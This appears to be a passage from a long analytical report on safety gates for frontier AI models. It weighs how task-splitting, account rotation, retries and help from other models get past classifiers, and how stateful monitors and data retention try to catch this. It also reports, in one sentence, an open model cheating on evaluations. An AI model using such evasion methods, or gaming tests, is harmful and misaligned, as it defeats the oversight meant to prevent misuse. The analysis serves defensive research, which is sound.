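The restarts make the 5% more impressive. If a gate blocks a step nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts would get the step through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To hold an attacker with hundreds of turns to 5%, the gate and the model's own refusals must have stopped most of these tasks consistently, not just on most attempts.

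Both Opus models also had cyber safeguards, so having a gate can't explain the difference. The most likely cause seems to be that Fable's gate covers more and has a much wider safety margin, although the models' trained refusals may also differ.

Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That also limits what we can conclude from the other 95%. A longer task offers more places to hide a step but also gives the gate more evidence, and this test doesn't show which effect is stronger. The system card also doesn't give the number of tasks, so the margin of error is unknown.

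The attacker was a single model that Anthropic developed as part of the work to improve the classifiers, so the gate may have been trained on attacks much like those in the test. Attackers using other methods, including Trajectory Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, did better in some cases.

Restarting also clears the earlier steps from the conversation, so some of the attacker's runs may have tested how the gate handles pieces spread over several conversations, which is a harder problem. Anthropic doesn't report how often the attacker restarted or whether restarting helped.

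The same attacker completed 57% of these short tasks using Opus 4.8, which was also publicly available, so a user who wanted one done would have had little reason to attack Fable. The test is good evidence that Fable's gate resists splitting, but it shows almost nothing about whether the gate kept these abilities from anyone.

### What a user can gain before the flag

The gate matters most on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can complete, where the concern is how late it fires. Anthropic's figure of 407 flagged runs out of 410 comes from ExploitBench. The total matches five attempts at each of 41 flaws under two conditions. In one, the model worked without interruption. In the other, the test software prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Each run could last up to 300 turns, and the flag came after 27 turns on average.

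Twenty-seven turns is a long time for the gate to take to fire on a task that nobody had tried to disguise or split up. A user who began with harmless steps would presumably get further before it fired, but no published result shows how much further.

Some flags may also have come very late. With an average of 27 turns, up to 27% of the flagged runs could have lasted 100 turns or more. The real share may be much lower, but Anthropic gives only the average.

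The model's progress in those turns is also unknown. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress toward a full exploit, starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Mythos 5 averaged 10.4 points in uninterrupted runs. If it earned them at an even pace over 300 turns, it would have had about one point by turn 27. It could well have had more, because the first points are the easiest and a successful run may end well before turn 300.

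Those early points may be of little use to an attacker. The weaker model, Opus 4.8, averaged 5.6 points on the same benchmark, so Fable gives no uplift in points until it scores higher than that. But Fable's early work could still help in ways that points don't measure. A strong model might use its first 27 turns to work out which approach will succeed, and a weaker model that continued from those notes could do better than one starting from nothing, which is how the published tests measured Opus 4.8.

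A developer can make the gate fire earlier, but it will then also flag more harmless conversations. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, with a threshold fixed in advance, the whole-conversation monitor raised its first flag before the first concretely harmful action in 89% of harmful conversations, and after the user had reached the goal in only 1%. The researchers examined 21 early flags from three monitors, and 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a message that the agent had not yet sent. Flagging preparation is useful for stopping misuse, but harmless users also draft messages and look people up, and the same threshold flagged 8% of the harmless conversations.

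A gate that hasn't fired early in a conversation may not become much more likely to fire later. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor flagged harmful requests more often once a conversation had passed about 2,000 tokens, but the rate stopped rising after the first several thousand. Later steps in a real conversation may repeat earlier evidence, or ordinary work may dilute it, whereas every question in the cheese example adds evidence.

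### Refusals that take earlier turns into account

The model itself can also connect the steps. Anthropic's policy experts reviewed test conversations with Mythos 5, run without deployment safeguards, and judged its handling of whole conversations to be its clearest improvement across subjects. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests, citing what its earlier answers already added up to. In tests on violent extremism, it continued to take earlier turns into account after the user proposed to "start fresh".

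Fable 5 has the same weights, so it may still refuse to finish a split task that gets past the gate. DecompBench shows that such refusals depend heavily on the model seeing the earlier steps. Even Opus 5 refused only 14.6% of split tasks when the history was cleared.

The observation comes from reading transcripts, so there is no rate to compare with the gate's. The examples also come from influence operations and extremism, where the finished product is recognisably bad. The model may be slower to refuse exploit work, because a half-built exploit looks a lot like half-finished debugging. Late refusal has the same drawback as late flagging, since a user who is collecting pieces keeps whatever the model has already provided. The reviewers noted that Mythos 5 sometimes gave more technical detail than it needed to at the start of a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear, although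 in their example the information was easy to find elsewhere.

A refusal can also set off a monitor. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, on the nine models with a usable threshold, the whole-conversation monitor flagged 82% to 99% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. It often gave the refusal a high score, apparently because the agent had named the harm it was declining to cause. These flags don't weaken security, but a developer who counts them would include many attempts that the model had already stopped.

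### How the gate does against the four standards

Within one conversation, Fable 5 does not meet the standard of no bypass. The automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks, and the outside specialists got further on a few of them.

In the launch tests, neither the automated attacker nor any outside tester found a way of splitting tasks that worked across the whole range, so the standard of no universal bypass held. It also held in the later tests of Fable 5.1. The question isn't settled, though, because the UK institute was still extending its method when Fable 5 launched.

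Whether the gate can be bypassed with little effort depends on the task. An automated attacker needs no skilled labour once built, so the few tasks it completed took little effort. It failed at the rest despite 400 turns and unlimited restarts, and Trajectory Labs needed five days for its one realistic exploit. On that evidence, the gate meets the standard for most whole tasks, at least against the attackers in these tests, but not for single answers, which the UK institute obtained within hours without splitting anything.

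The evidence is thinnest on whether bypasses give useful uplift. The short tasks that got through gave little, since Opus 4.8 would do most tasks of that kind. For long exploit work, the uplift depends on what Fable 5 produces before the gate fires. Anthropic could largely settle that by publishing the ExploitBench scores at the turn when the gate fired.

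## Tasks split across sessions and accounts

A gate that rereads the whole conversation no longer has access to the earlier requests once the user starts a new conversation. The agents in DecompBench lost evidence between steps in the same way. To reconnect the steps, a provider has to store earlier requests and identify which came from the same person.

Requests are easy to store but hard to link. A provider can link them by account, payment method, network address, timing or similar content, but all of these signals are sometimes wrong. If a cook opens a second account, the provider may treat them as two people and miss a task split between the accounts. The provider may also treat everyone on a cookery school's network as one person and mistake their separate, innocent questions for a plan.

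### What splitting gains for someone who can't do the task alone

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assumed an attacker with two models: a weak one that never refuses and a strong one with safeguards. The weak model can't do the task, since otherwise the attacker would have no need of the strong one. They measured

uplift = success rate using the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

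Existing question sets couldn't be used to test whether a safeguard works, because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the WMDP questions into 4,800 that were more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, plus a set on cybersecurity.

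The table gives the share of the biology questions that each strong model helped to answer correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two splitting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
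| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Splitting a task into smaller questions helped most with the models that refused most often. The effect was especially clear on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks well but still answered 48.3% of the smaller questions.

The uplift is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6%, because the questions are multiple choice and the weak model scored close to guessing. If each question has four options, guessing scores 25%, and the uplift from GPT-5 is about 25 percentage points. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions than on the biology questions. Splitting also made the final answers worse on questions that a strong model would answer openly.

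### A memory for each user

The researchers then tested how well Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, could spot the split questions one at a time. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

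Their stateful defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from a user's history and shows them to a classifier along with each new message. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the specially trained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the most recent, because harmless messages soon push older evidence out of a fixed window. But false positives still rose significantly for every classifier when a harmful user also sent many harmless messages. The researchers tested the classifiers on artificial users, each made by drawing 10 to 400 messages from pools of harmful and harmless questions. Even the harmless questions came from a test about dangerous knowledge.

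This defence works only if every message can be traced to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but point out that each new account takes effort and perhaps another payment method, and that the switching itself may look unusual.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

A provider can also link requests by their content, regardless of which account sent them. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026, whose results within one conversation appear above, works this way. It turns each agent's context into a vector and adds it to a cluster of similar contexts from other users. A small model scores each context for suspicion. When the combined score of the most suspicious contexts in a cluster is high enough, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form an attack. The monitor adds almost no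 delay to about 99% of requests.

In tests on cyber attacks whose steps ran in separate contexts, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of the attacks at modest false-positive rates. It caught far more when the steps ran in a single context.

In the main comparison, a campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while wrongly blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while wrongly blocking a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and 1.47% of the harmless ones wrongly blocked, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 55%.

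Linking by content therefore adds roughly ten percentage points, which helps but falls far short of solving the problem. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

The monitor's red-teamers used 1,159 user identities and found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack across several clusters. The final version therefore compares each request with a set of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variations of the same attempt across accounts.

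### Ten thousand cooks and one cheesemaker

The cheese ban shows why a provider can't keep loosening its criteria for linking accounts until it catches everyone. Suppose 10,000 honest cooks each ask one question a day, and 5% of the questions are about heating, 5% about souring, 5% about straining and 5% about salting. One cheesemaker asks about all four steps, using a different account for each. The gate sorts accounts into groups and restricts every account in a group whose questions together cover all four steps.

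If a group contains g honest cooks thrown together by chance, the probability that they cover all four steps between them is

1 − 4(0.95)ᵍ + 6(0.90)ᵍ − 4(0.85)ᵍ + (0.80)ᵍ

| Accounts count as linked if they share | Honest cooks per group | Honest cooks restricted |
|---|---|---|
| A login | 1 | 0 |
| A payment card | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| A network | 10 | 170 |
| A neighbourhood | 20 | 1,520 |
| A town | 50 | 7,220 |

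Linking accounts by login misses the cheesemaker, who uses four of them. If one card paid for all four, linking by payment catches the cheesemaker while restricting almost no honest cooks. But if the accounts share only a town, the gate has to restrict 7,220 honest cooks to catch the cheesemaker. In that case, it would be better to block every question about straining without linking accounts, which would affect only 500 honest cooks.

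The number of false blocks also depends on how many cooks ask about each step. If only 1% asked about each one, the town rule would restrict about 226 people. Blocking the straining question would still restrict fewer, at 100.

### What permitted answers give away

Before anyone had built these monitors, David Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a filter can approve each answer individually and still let a user assemble a forbidden answer by combining them. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), they introduced a measure of this problem called impermissible information leakage, which is how much the permitted answers reveal about the answer to a forbidden question.

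A simplified version compares the person's chance of giving the right forbidden answer before and after:

leakage in bits = log₂(chance after / chance before)

Suppose the forbidden question has four possible answers, so a guesser is right 25% of the time. If a few answers, each permitted on its own, together raise that to 80%, the total leakage is log₂(3.2), or about 1.7 bits out of a possible 2.

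A provider could try to guarantee that the total stays below some limit, whatever the user asks, but Glukhov and colleagues proved that any such guarantee reduces usefulness. In the cheese example, a custard cook needs to know what makes milk curdle to avoid it, and a cheesemaker needs the same fact to make it happen, so an answer too vague to help the cheesemaker won't help the custard cook either.

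The theory measures what a person could infer, but it gives little evidence of what real attackers gain. Glukhov and colleagues tested it on questions from the WMDP benchmark. Brown and colleagues point out that strong models answer those questions when asked directly, and that splitting them makes the answers less accurate. A real attacker would therefore have had no reason to split them. A large leak also doesn't amount to uplift if the same facts are in a library.

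### The limit when nothing links the accounts

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked how well the best possible defence could do if attackers can open accounts that the provider cannot link. They distinguished the group of requests that a provider can link, which it can observe, from the group whose answers end up with one person, which it cannot.

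Suppose three accounts ask about souring, straining and salting, and the provider's records are identical whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one cheesemaker. Any rule the provider applies to those records will treat the two cases alike. Better classifiers, probes and closer inspection of the model's replies don't help, because they all work from the same records.

To find the limit, Sun and colleagues gave an imaginary defender every advantage short of knowing who combines the answers. It remembers all requests, has unlimited computing power, and knows exactly which step each request serves. They then assumed that:

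- the attacker can't finish the task without an answer to every step;
- the attacker gets one attempt at each step;
- for each step, some harmless users make requests that provide the same thing;
- given everything the provider can observe, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any one of those requests.

The defender needs to block only one step, so it should choose the one that the fewest harmless users ask about. In the cheese example, 500 honest cooks ask about each step, so any step will do. If the gate blocks each straining question with probability r, it stops the cheesemaker with probability r and blocks 500r honest cooks on average. For a single task, the lowest possible success rate for the attacker is therefore

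attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of harmless requests blocked and D is the number of harmless requests for the least popular step. Blocking 250 cooks halves the cheesemaker's chances, and stopping the cheesemaker for certain means blocking all 500. When the attacker's requests and the harmless ones arrive in indistinguishable groups, more protection always means more false blocks.

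The gate can block fewer harmless requests if harmless users are recognisable. Suppose the honest cooks keep returning on familiar accounts, while the cheesemaker always appears on a new one. The gate can then block newcomers who ask about straining and leave everyone else alone. In the researchers' dataset, a defence of this kind stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same steps. When harmless users also arrived on new accounts, the share of harmless requests blocked rose to 17.5%.

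Retries weaken this advantage. If users try each step up to R times, the limit becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β)))

Here β is the share of harmless look-alike requests that the gate blocks, counting retries, and d is the share of harmless users who want the least popular step. With four equally popular steps, d is 25%. If the gate is allowed to block 10% of look-alike requests, the cheesemaker succeeds 60% of the time with one attempt, 79% with two and 91% with five.

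Part of that rise comes from how the formula counts false blocks. To stop a user who tries five times, the gate has to block five requests, and an honest cook it stops by mistake also adds five to the total. Sun and colleagues show that if a provider counts blocked people instead of blocked requests, the limit doesn't change with retries. A provider that cares how many customers it turns away therefore has less reason to worry about the formula, but its defence would still have to block the same disguised user every time.

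### How actual defences compared

The researchers tested the theory on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked to do the whole task at once. They also used 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They wanted a defence to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed on the first attempt | Look-alike requests blocked |
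|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic defence within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knows which step each request serves, treats all users as one | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knows which step each request serves, tracks linkable groups, attacker uses new identities | 100% | 0% |
| Knows who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The third and fourth defences interpret every request correctly, but neither is usable. The last defence has the one fact that a provider lacks, and it makes no mistakes. This is strong evidence that the difficulty is in linking requests rather than interpreting them.

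Retries greatly weakened the realistic defences. Under favourable conditions, two of them held the attack success rate to about 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but a single retry raised both rates to nearly 99%. An attacker that learned only from which requests went through reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted.

These results come from a deliberately hard test. The tasks are synthetic, models wrote the look-alike requests, and nobody knows how many such requests a real service receives. In a version with about one look-alike for each attack request, one defence within the caps held attack success to about 40% on the first attempt, but that rose to 84% by the fifth. The study also adapted existing monitors, including the clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues, to use requests alone, so they may do better with access to an agent's tool use.

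### What a real service can change

The limit holds only while the provider can't link new identities to earlier ones and retries are easy, and a provider can weaken both conditions. Payment and identity checks make new accounts harder to open and give the provider another way to connect them. Rate limits, or a delay after each block, reduce the number of retries. Vetting, as for Mythos, lets the provider recognise some harmless users. A provider can also make the answers harder to combine outside its system, for example by letting an agent run code only in a sandbox (a closed test environment).

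Sun and colleagues list measures like these as ways to avoid their result, but warn that the measures restrict access and that attackers will try to evade them. Identity checks also exclude honest people who can't or won't identify themselves.

### Thirty days of everybody's requests

Anthropic has responded mainly by storing users' conversations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* made 30-day retention a condition of using Mythos-class models from June 9, 2026, including for some business customers who had arranged for the company to store nothing. Little changed for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The company gives two examples of attacks that are only visible across many requests: sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and running long espionage or extortion campaigns.

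By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic also promises not to train models on the data.

A thirty-day record may be too short to catch the slowest attacks. If someone spread the queries for a weapons project evenly over three months, the record would never hold more than about a third of them at once, unless an early query was flagged.

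But 30 days was too long for many businesses. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted their use internally.

That article's headline overstates what Anthropic did next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, offered eligible customers a way to hold the data themselves. The records sit in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them for signs of misuse. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any retention until the system was ready. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Customers without a special arrangement still use Fable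 5.2 under the standard 30-day rule.

The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert goes to the customer's security team and contains no prompts or responses. No staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

This protects privacy well, and it suits a company whose employee misuses the model or whose agent does more than it should. It helps much less if the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the alert. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations, which reduces that risk. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether the scanner can connect a task split between two customers who each hold their own records. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment,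 which would seem to make the parts of a split task harder to connect.

### How providers caught real cases

The best-documented case of a split task is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and passed them to separate Claude agents. The operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

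Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic doesn't say that it discovered the campaign by linking evidence from separate sessions, as Brown and colleagues describe. It says that it banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, so at least some of the linking probably came after the first detection.

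Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a similar operation. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly fifty organisations, using a lead agent to divide the work among many other agents. It saved target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, so the attackers had a continuous record of the campaign even if a monitor looked at each session alone. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say how it detected the group.

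Stolen accounts make linking even harder. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys (the credentials that let software use a model) taken from Anthropic's customers, and a criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. The account leads to the victim, so checking the account holder's identity doesn't help. The provider has to notice that the account is being used in an unusual way, and Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for wanting to store traffic.

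None of the cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't test the gates on those models. Published reports include only operations somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of split tasks a provider catches.

Some of the most useful evidence came from outside the conversations. In the same 2026 report, Anthropic says it linked about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account through shared web hosting. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside investigative group. The limit Sun and colleagues proved doesn't apply to this kind of evidence because the evidence doesn't come from the requests.

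## Help from other models

A user who splits a task across accounts still leaves every piece in one company's records. A user who takes part of the work to another company's model, or to one running on their own machine, removes that part from the records. This can happen in three ways:

- **Another model does the whole task.** The gated provider receives no request, so it has nothing to detect.
- **Another model does only the steps that the gated model would withhold.** The provider sees requests that it permits, and each is harmless taken alone.
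- **Somebody trains another model on the gated model's permitted answers.** The provider sees a great many ordinary requests, and only their number or pattern looks odd.

Under the cheese ban, a cook who uses a model with no cheese rule never contacts the developer. A cook who needs help with one problem asks the gated model why acid makes milk clump. A company that wants its own kitchen assistant collects 100,000 answers about custard, yoghurt and sauces and trains the assistant on them.

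### Borrowing only the hard step

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own.

Later work supports this but suggests that the gain varies. In the 2025 study by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, help from GPT-5 raised a weak model's score on biology questions by roughly 25 percentage points, with smaller gains on cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs sometimes used a second model against Fable 5.1 and got only partial successes.

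A user gains most from a gated model's help when the ungated model is good at nearly every step of a task and poor at one. Suppose an ungated model writing a four-step paneer recipe gets each of the first three steps right 90% of the time but the fourth only 20% of the time. It then produces a good recipe in about 15% of attempts (0.9³ × 0.2). If the user takes the fourth step to a gated model that gets it right 90% of the time, the figure rises to 66%. A newer ungated model that gets the fourth step right 60% of the time would succeed alone in 44% of attempts, and the gated model's help would raise that by only half, to the same 66%.

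Hard steps often need context, which gives the provider its best chance of noticing. A cook can ask about curdling in one sentence, but a programmer stuck on the hardest part of an exploit may have to show the model the code written so far, which can trigger the gate.

### The comparison after the Amazon report

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's gate, Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. The models that found the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

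Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new was a good argument for lifting the export controls. The company chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself. Its post doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much information it gave the other models about where to look. A flaw is much easier to find when the prompt identifies the file that contains it.

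There is little outside evidence for Anthropic's result. The CAISI opinion that Anthropic relays covers the strength of the safeguards but not what weaker models can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions that the security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed parts of Amazon's report. She thought the government's response was out of line with the research, but her review did not repeat the tests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of Mythos's bugs without such models. Anthropic's result is therefore plausible, but it would be more convincing if an outside laboratory had repeated it.

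### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common severity scale. The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level, or saves experts a lot of time | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
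| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill with AI | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow technique exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software.

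Capability gain is measured against other firms' models, so a competitor's release can lower a jailbreak's score even if the jailbreak hasn't changed. The same comparison helps define what the gate should block, because Anthropic rates a search for vulnerabilities as high-risk only if other widely available models couldn't find them.

If two companies' models both break easily, each company can count the other's as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak near zero on the scale. The draft doesn't specify whether a jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool. The scale also gives no score to a user who gets help with one harmless step, because that user hasn't bypassed anything.

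In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is modeled on CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that security teams use to rate software flaws.

Resilient Cyber, writing about Anthropic's earlier draft, welcomed the idea but warned that CVSS scores had proved a poor guide to which flaws to fix first because they leave out context. The same jailbreak is far more serious on a model that controls a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also doubts that a scale will be credible if the companies it rates maintain it. It prefers a scheme from OWASP, a software security organisation, but the newsletter's author is a founding member of that scheme. Moving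 the work to the Forum doesn't remove the doubt, because the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director (Meserole, 2026).

### The best ungated model as the ceiling

A gate can't withhold what a user can easily get elsewhere. For any one task, the most that suppression can withhold is

S − max(F, O), or zero if that is negative

S is the gated model's chance of completing the task with its gate off, and F is the fallback model's chance. O is the chance of the best other model that anyone can use for the task without an effective gate.

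CyberGym scores show how quickly this can change. In June, Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, 5.7 points above the fallback. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives its CyberGym score as 84.5%, so the gate was then withholding no capability, as measured by average score, that GLM-5.3 lacked.

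But two models with the same average score may fail on different tasks. If GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 failed independently, at least one of them would solve about 97% of CyberGym tasks. Their failures are surely not independent, but a user with both models could still do better than a user with one.

Anthropic controls F. Because it kept Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback for Fable 5.1, the difference between the full model and the fallback on the Firefox test grew from 79.6 to 89.2 points. But Anthropic doesn't control O, which includes closed models with weak safeguards. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

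A safeguard that holds in one test can still fail later. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Newer models also still differ in how well their safeguards hold. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards, measured in November, at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on the Google model and 49 on the OpenAI one.

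### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models limit what suppression can achieve more firmly than weakly guarded closed models do, because their developers can't repair them after release. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that a downloaded model has no provider filters and that nobody can revoke access to it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model.

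Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and argues for caution about open ones. They also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that, in this comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks with open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while the previous version, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

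Other organisations have measured the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2.

| Assessment | Open model | What it matches on cyber | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) on narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long ones | 4–7 months |
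| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) on building exploits | About 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

Anthropic's estimate is within the range of the others, so its commercial interest doesn't seem to have distorted this comparison much. GLM-5.3's scores deserve some caution. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the model completed some multistage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

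The lag has probably shortened. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The most that Fable 5's cyber gate could withhold shrank quickly. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Once GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview, the gate was withholding little more than whatever lead Mythos 5 had over Mythos Preview, at least on exploit-building. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 have since moved the closed frontier ahead again, so the gate on Fable 5.2 very likely withholds more than Fable 5's did by September.

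If the lag stays near six months, suppression delays access to each new ability by about that long. The delay can be useful to defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The delay is much less useful if defenders don't repair what they find in that time.

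Matching scores also don't prove that harm follows. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because no provider keeps logs when attackers run the model on their own computers.

All these measurements concern cybersecurity. The lag could be longer in biology if developers of open models filter dangerous material out of their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

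### Gates against distillation

Anthropic also tries to slow other developers down. If a company trains a model on Fable's answers, some of Fable's ability may reach the public without safeguards. Fable 5's distillation gate sends the requests it flags to Opus 4.8, so the other developer gets a weaker model's answers to train on.

This gate can miss more requests than the cyber gate and still be useful. One missed cyber request may give an attacker the answer they need, but one answer is almost worthless as training data. If the gate catches 60% of a distiller's requests, the resulting training data is 40% Fable and 60% Opus 4.8, which probably makes the student model worse. The requests are hard to catch because each one looks ordinary. If a company spreads them over thousands of accounts, they are also hard to link, as with split tasks.

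Topic gates offer only partial protection here. They keep exploits out of the training data, but a model trained on the permitted answers can still learn programming and planning, and the other developer can add the restricted skill through its own training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. That kind of practice doesn't require any answers a gate would block, whether or not GLM-5.3 also learned from American models.

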